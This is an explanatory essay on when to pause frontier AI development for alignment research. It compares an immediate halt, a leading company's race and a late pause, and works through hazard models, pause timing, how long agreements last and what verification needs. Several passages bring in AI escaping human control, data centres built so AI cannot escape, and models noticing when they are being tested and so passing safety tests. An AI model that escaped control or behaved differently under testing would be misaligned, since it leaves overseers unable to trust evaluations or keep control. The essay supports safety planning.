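Someone has to decide when to stop building stronger models so that alignment research can catch up, before there is better evidence that AI can do that research. People's answers depend on how long they think restraint can last and how much they think alignment research depends on capable AI.

### Three schedules

Yudkowsky and Soares would halt AI development now. Their plan works if governments can sustain the halt for decades and people can solve alignment with roughly today's AI. If researchers are as stuck as Yudkowsky and Soares think, a halt that collapsed after ten years might leave alignment research about where it is now.

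People who expect governments to fail want the most careful company to build an aligned AI before careless rivals build an unaligned one. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a case where a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and willing to slow down for several months. The company would do best to move fast until its AI can help with alignment research, then use its lead to do that research. It needs no treaty, but it has to finish before its rivals catch up.

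*Plan A* would let AI advance to expert level, then pause development and put the AI to work on alignment. This requires an agreement that lasts about a decade. It also requires AI that can do a great deal of alignment research before it can escape human control.

| Schedule | How long restraint must last | What must be true of alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Halt now and wait | Decades, everywhere | Humans, perhaps enhanced ones, can do it with about today's AI |
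| Build an aligned AI before careless rivals build theirs | Months, at the leading company | It is quick enough to finish within the company's lead |
| Advance to expert level, pause, and use AI labour | About a decade, in the US and China at least | Expert-level AI makes it much faster, and people can control that AI |

If restraint lasts only months and alignment takes decades even with AI's help, none of these schedules works.

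### How the danger adds up

The economist Li Gan, who modelled how long a pause agreement can hold, has also modelled when a pause does the most good. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, as a hazard. The hazard is the rate per month at which catastrophe strikes, given that it has not happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

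F measures AI capability from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when AI beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The term h(F) is the monthly danger of having a model with capability F in use. The term k(F) is the danger of advancing, since nobody yet knows how a stronger model will behave. "Speed" is how fast capability is rising. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each additional 0.69 of S halves both dangers.

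Slowing down makes AI development safer only if researchers use the extra time to learn something. A company that advances slowly still takes all the same steps, and it spends longer at each dangerous level. In Gan's main scenario, a rule that cut capability research to 7.7 percent of a company's compute would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research produced no new knowledge.

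The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan takes the starting point from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In that example, AI at full speed goes from F = 0 to F = 1 in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which means H is 1.39. The 75 percent figure is a judgement, and many people would put the risk much lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

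Now suppose developers pause for 12 months before the dangerous stretch and then carry on exactly as they would have done. Ignore any risk during the pause. If safety research adds 0.086 to S each month, it adds 1.03 over the year. The cumulative hazard falls to 1.39 × e^(−1.03), or 0.49, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 39 percent. Gan chose this rate to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that strict safety rules could cut the risk to about 40 percent. Nobody has measured the real rate, and the result depends heavily on it:

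| Knowledge added each month | Risk after a 6-month pause | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0086 | 73% | 71% | 68% | 39% |
| 0.086 | 56% | 39% | 16% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 34% | 12% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

The ten-year figures are too optimistic, because they assume that researchers never run out of easy problems. But the table helps explain why people who agree about the danger can recommend pauses of such different lengths. Someone who believes the top row will think a company's six-month lead is nearly useless and ask for a pause of decades. Amodei's extra year or two makes sense to someone who believes one of the lower rows.

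### Whether to pause early or late

In the table, the rate of alignment research is fixed. If that research depends on capable AI, it will speed up as AI improves, which is a reason to wait before pausing.

The more research depends on capable AI, the later a pause can start and still be better than pausing now. Suppose research today adds 0.0086 a month, and capable AI would make it ten times as productive. A one-year pause now would leave 90 percent of the cumulative hazard in place, while a one-year pause once capable AI is available would leave only 36 percent of the hazard still ahead. The later pause is better if it starts before about 85 percent of the hazard has passed. If research already adds 0.086 a month, a tenfold improvement helps much less, and the later pause is better only if it starts before about 36 percent of the hazard has passed.

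This comparison still ignores the risk during the pause, which grows with capability because people are living with a more dangerous model. Gan's full model includes it. In the main version, a company pauses for 12 months and moves the compute it was using for capability research into safety research:

| What Gan assumes | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
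|---|---|---|---|
| Research stays equally productive, and its lessons last | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Research becomes three times as productive | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Half of the knowledge becomes useless as AI advances | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Both of these changes | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

More productive research does not by itself justify waiting in this model, because the gain is smaller than the danger people face in the meantime. Waiting is clearly better only if much of what researchers learn from early models also stops being useful. But Gan's threefold improvement is modest compared with Kokotajlo's billion AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than humans. A much larger improvement could justify waiting even if the early lessons remained useful.

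Early lessons can certainly go out of date. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, imagines a long slowdown before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers would have had to throw away most of their safety work when the new design arrived. The author gives these odds of a great future:

| Policy | Chance of a great future |
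|---|---|
| Ten years of *Plan A*, carried out well | 95% |
| Ten years of uniform slowdown under strict limits on compute | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

These are guesses by one person, who helped write the plan. They still illustrate how ten years spent studying the wrong systems, or without enough compute for alignment research, could achieve much less than ten years spent well. The author even thinks a five-year slowdown could reduce the risk more than a ten-year one if AI did far more alignment research during the five years.

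A pause can also come too late. In Gan's scenario, AI covers the upper half of the capability range in the last 3 of the 18 months, and three quarters of the danger falls in those months. After month 15.9, the current model is so dangerous that stopping to do research at the usual rate would increase the total risk. Pausing too early is a much smaller mistake. Even in the case that most favours waiting, a company that paused at once instead of in month 9.2 would add only about 3 percentage points of risk. This is a good reason to err on the early side, provided the pause can last.

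### What happens when development restarts

Companies would probably keep adding chips during a pause unless an agreement stopped them. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a company that paused for a year would restart with four times as much. Gan also assumes that four times the compute doubles the speed of research, so capability would then rise twice as fast as before at any given level, and researchers would have half as long to notice a problem.

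The company could use the extra compute for safety instead. With four times the compute, it could match its old rate of progress using an eighth of its chips rather than half. In one of Gan's policies, the company uses all its compute for safety research for a year, then returns to its old rate of progress and puts the remaining compute into safety. That cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 2 percent. But customers get no service for 30 months, so no company is likely to choose this policy while rivals are selling to its customers.

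In Gan's model, a pause followed by a fast restart can reduce the risk. A year-long pause at the start would lower it by almost 5 points even if nobody learned anything in that time, because the company would then pass through the dangerous levels more quickly. The same pause would increase the risk if it began after month 12.8. However, Gan assumes that a step up in capability is equally dangerous whether the company takes it quickly or slowly. This seems optimistic, since people need time to test each model and fix its faults. Gan accepts that a fast restart could add to the risk if hurried steps are more dangerous.

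*Plan A* would make the new compute easy to destroy if the deal failed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that each country could keep a smaller reserve in "cold storage". After such a failure, both countries would fall back on these reserves, which would roughly preserve the balance of power from before the deal.

### How long an agreement might last

The restart matters a great deal if agreements are likely to fail. One of *Plan A*'s authors estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years, as *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports. If the yearly risk stayed the same, it would be about 6.7 percent, and the chance of survival would fall like this:

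| Age of the agreement | Chance that it is still working |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% |
| 20 years | 25% |
| 45 years | 4% |
| 80 years | 0.4% |

These figures are a serious problem for a halt meant to last until enhanced humans can grow up and do the research. Supporters can reply that the yearly risk may fall as governments get used to the agreement. But it could also rise, because growing compute leaves less time to respond to cheating. That is why the agreement in Gan's earlier model holds for less than two years.

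A late pause has a related weakness, because the agreement ages while AI is still advancing. *Plan A*'s deal would be about six years old when its pause began and eleven when it ended. At the same yearly risk, the deal would have a 66 percent chance of surviving until the pause began and a 47 percent chance of surviving until it ended. An agreement that started with the pause would avoid the risk of collapsing beforehand, but rivals would have to agree to stop just as AI was becoming most valuable.

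### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent most of these deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) therefore compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. At that death rate, the average person would live another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy whenever:

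(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

So launching would lengthen people's lives on average as long as the risk was below 97 percent. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent.

The choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting until the launch is safer. Bostrom's next model includes it. Let p be the chance that a launch today kills everyone, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death today, 1/40, and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The best time to wait, in years, is:

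(1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the answer is zero or less, waiting would cost more years of life than it saved. The formula gives these results:

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
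| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense when the risk is high and safety work is slow but still useful. If the work is very fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it is very slow, they gain little by waiting while others die.

Gan's numbers can also be used in Bostrom's formula, but only roughly, because safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe directly in Bostrom's model and reduces the hazard in Gan's. With a 75 percent risk and Gan's main research rate, the best wait is about 3.4 years, or about 13 years if research is a tenth as productive. So even someone who counts every death from delay should want to wait for years if they share the AI Futures Project's fears.

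Other versions change the results somewhat. People should wait longer if they care less about the distant future, because they value those extra centuries less, or if they would not bet their present life on an even chance of doubling it. They should wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. Giving extra weight to the interests of the old, the sick and the poor also shortens the wait, because they have the most to gain from an early launch.

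Bostrom then allows for safety work speeding up once a system that could become superintelligent exists, because researchers could test the real system, find out how it fails and get its help. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then slower progress. In many cases the best plan is to reach this stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using the system widely, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan resembles *Plan A*'s late pause, but the pause is usually much shorter and development may speed up beforehand.

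### People who do not exist yet

All of these results count only people alive now. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* describes Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Counting future generations would change the answer a lot. Suppose humanity's future could contain 800 billion people, about a hundred times the present population. Each percentage point of extinction risk would then mean 8 billion fewer expected lives, about as many people as die in 130 years at the present rate. Someone who counted those lives equally would accept a very long delay to reduce the risk slightly. Bostrom notes that work published in 2003 had already shown that long delays could be best on this view.

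Bostrom doesn't claim that counting only existing people is the right approach. According to a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, Bostrom originally planned to include an analysis aimed at minimising the risk of extinction, but set it aside to keep the paper from growing even longer. The published results are therefore evidence about what may be good for people alive today, and only part of an argument about what humanity should do.

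They may also help to predict what powerful people will want. Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than would be rational for humanity as a whole. An ageing president or chief executive could therefore have a personal reason to launch too early, even after accepting that the danger is real.

Delay also puts future generations at risk. Alexander mentions nuclear war, engineered pandemics and failing politics as dangers that AI might help with. The longer people work on alignment, the smaller the risk from AI becomes, but these other risks build up. Eventually another year of waiting does more harm than good. Alexander thinks that point comes after decades rather than centuries, which would allow *Plan A* and perhaps a generation-long halt, but not a permanent one.

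### Why the right moment is hard to recognise

A late pause requires people to notice when AI has become useful enough to help, and then to stop before it becomes too dangerous. In Gan's scenario, capability rises slowly for about a year and then very fast. A government that reviewed the evidence every three months could decide in month 15 that there was no emergency and find at its next review that AI had already reached the top of the scale.

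Tests would help only partly. In Bostrom's model, researchers test the system each time they have reduced its risk by a fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the remaining risk. A system with a 95 percent chance of killing everyone would nearly always fail, but one with a 20 percent chance would pass three tests in a row about half the time. Real tests could be less reliable, because models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested.

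If nothing bad happens after an early pause, people may also decide that it was pointless, even if it worked, and refuse to pause again when it matters. When developers are ready to launch, each new cohort of leaders may prefer to wait a little longer. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Competition would usually prevent endless delay, but a single international authority could keep extending a pause that was meant to be short.

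A government that tries to avoid these judgements by fixing a limit on danger and a date in advance might be unable to keep to both, as Gan shows. Suppose it promises to keep the chance of catastrophe below about 5 percent a month and to delay progress by no more than a year. Without safety research, the most capable model in Gan's scenario would exceed that limit 57 times over. Even with all compute devoted to safety, researchers would need at least 17 months to learn enough. If their work were only half as productive as Gan assumes, they would need more than 34 months, but the 18 months of normal development and the year's delay allow only 30. The government would then have to accept more danger or a longer delay.

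The productivity of alignment research is one of the most useful things to measure before a pause. If a year of research on current models produces methods that still work on their successors, a short pause could be enough. If most of the methods fail on the successors, the pause will have to be longer or start later.

### What each schedule needs beforehand

An immediate halt needs inspectors, a register of chips and legal authority to order companies to stop. Its supporters would also have to begin research on human enhancement straight away, since the results could take a generation. Governments would need rules for ending the halt, including a limit on how quickly companies could use the compute they had accumulated.

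A company that hopes to be the first to build aligned AI has to protect its lead. If a rival steals its model, the company may suddenly lose the months it planned to spend on safety. It should also decide in advance which test results would make it stop, while less money depends on the decision, and let outsiders see whether it keeps to that decision. It will need compute set aside for alignment research and a way to check the work of any AI systems it uses as researchers. Otherwise it could spend its whole lead working out how to use those systems.

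A late pause under an agreement needs the most preparation. The US and China would have to build data centres that AI cannot escape from, install equipment that shows what the chips are doing, and agree on how to measure capability. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capability and prepare ways to verify compliance.

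The United States could act sooner within its own borders. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already make American companies slow down "with essentially no further preparation". But slowing only American companies would use up the country's lead over China.

If engineers began work in January 2027 on the equipment for checking a rival's chips, it might not be ready until January 2029, just after Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research. A government that waited for an unmistakable warning before ordering the equipment would probably have to begin its pause without that equipment.
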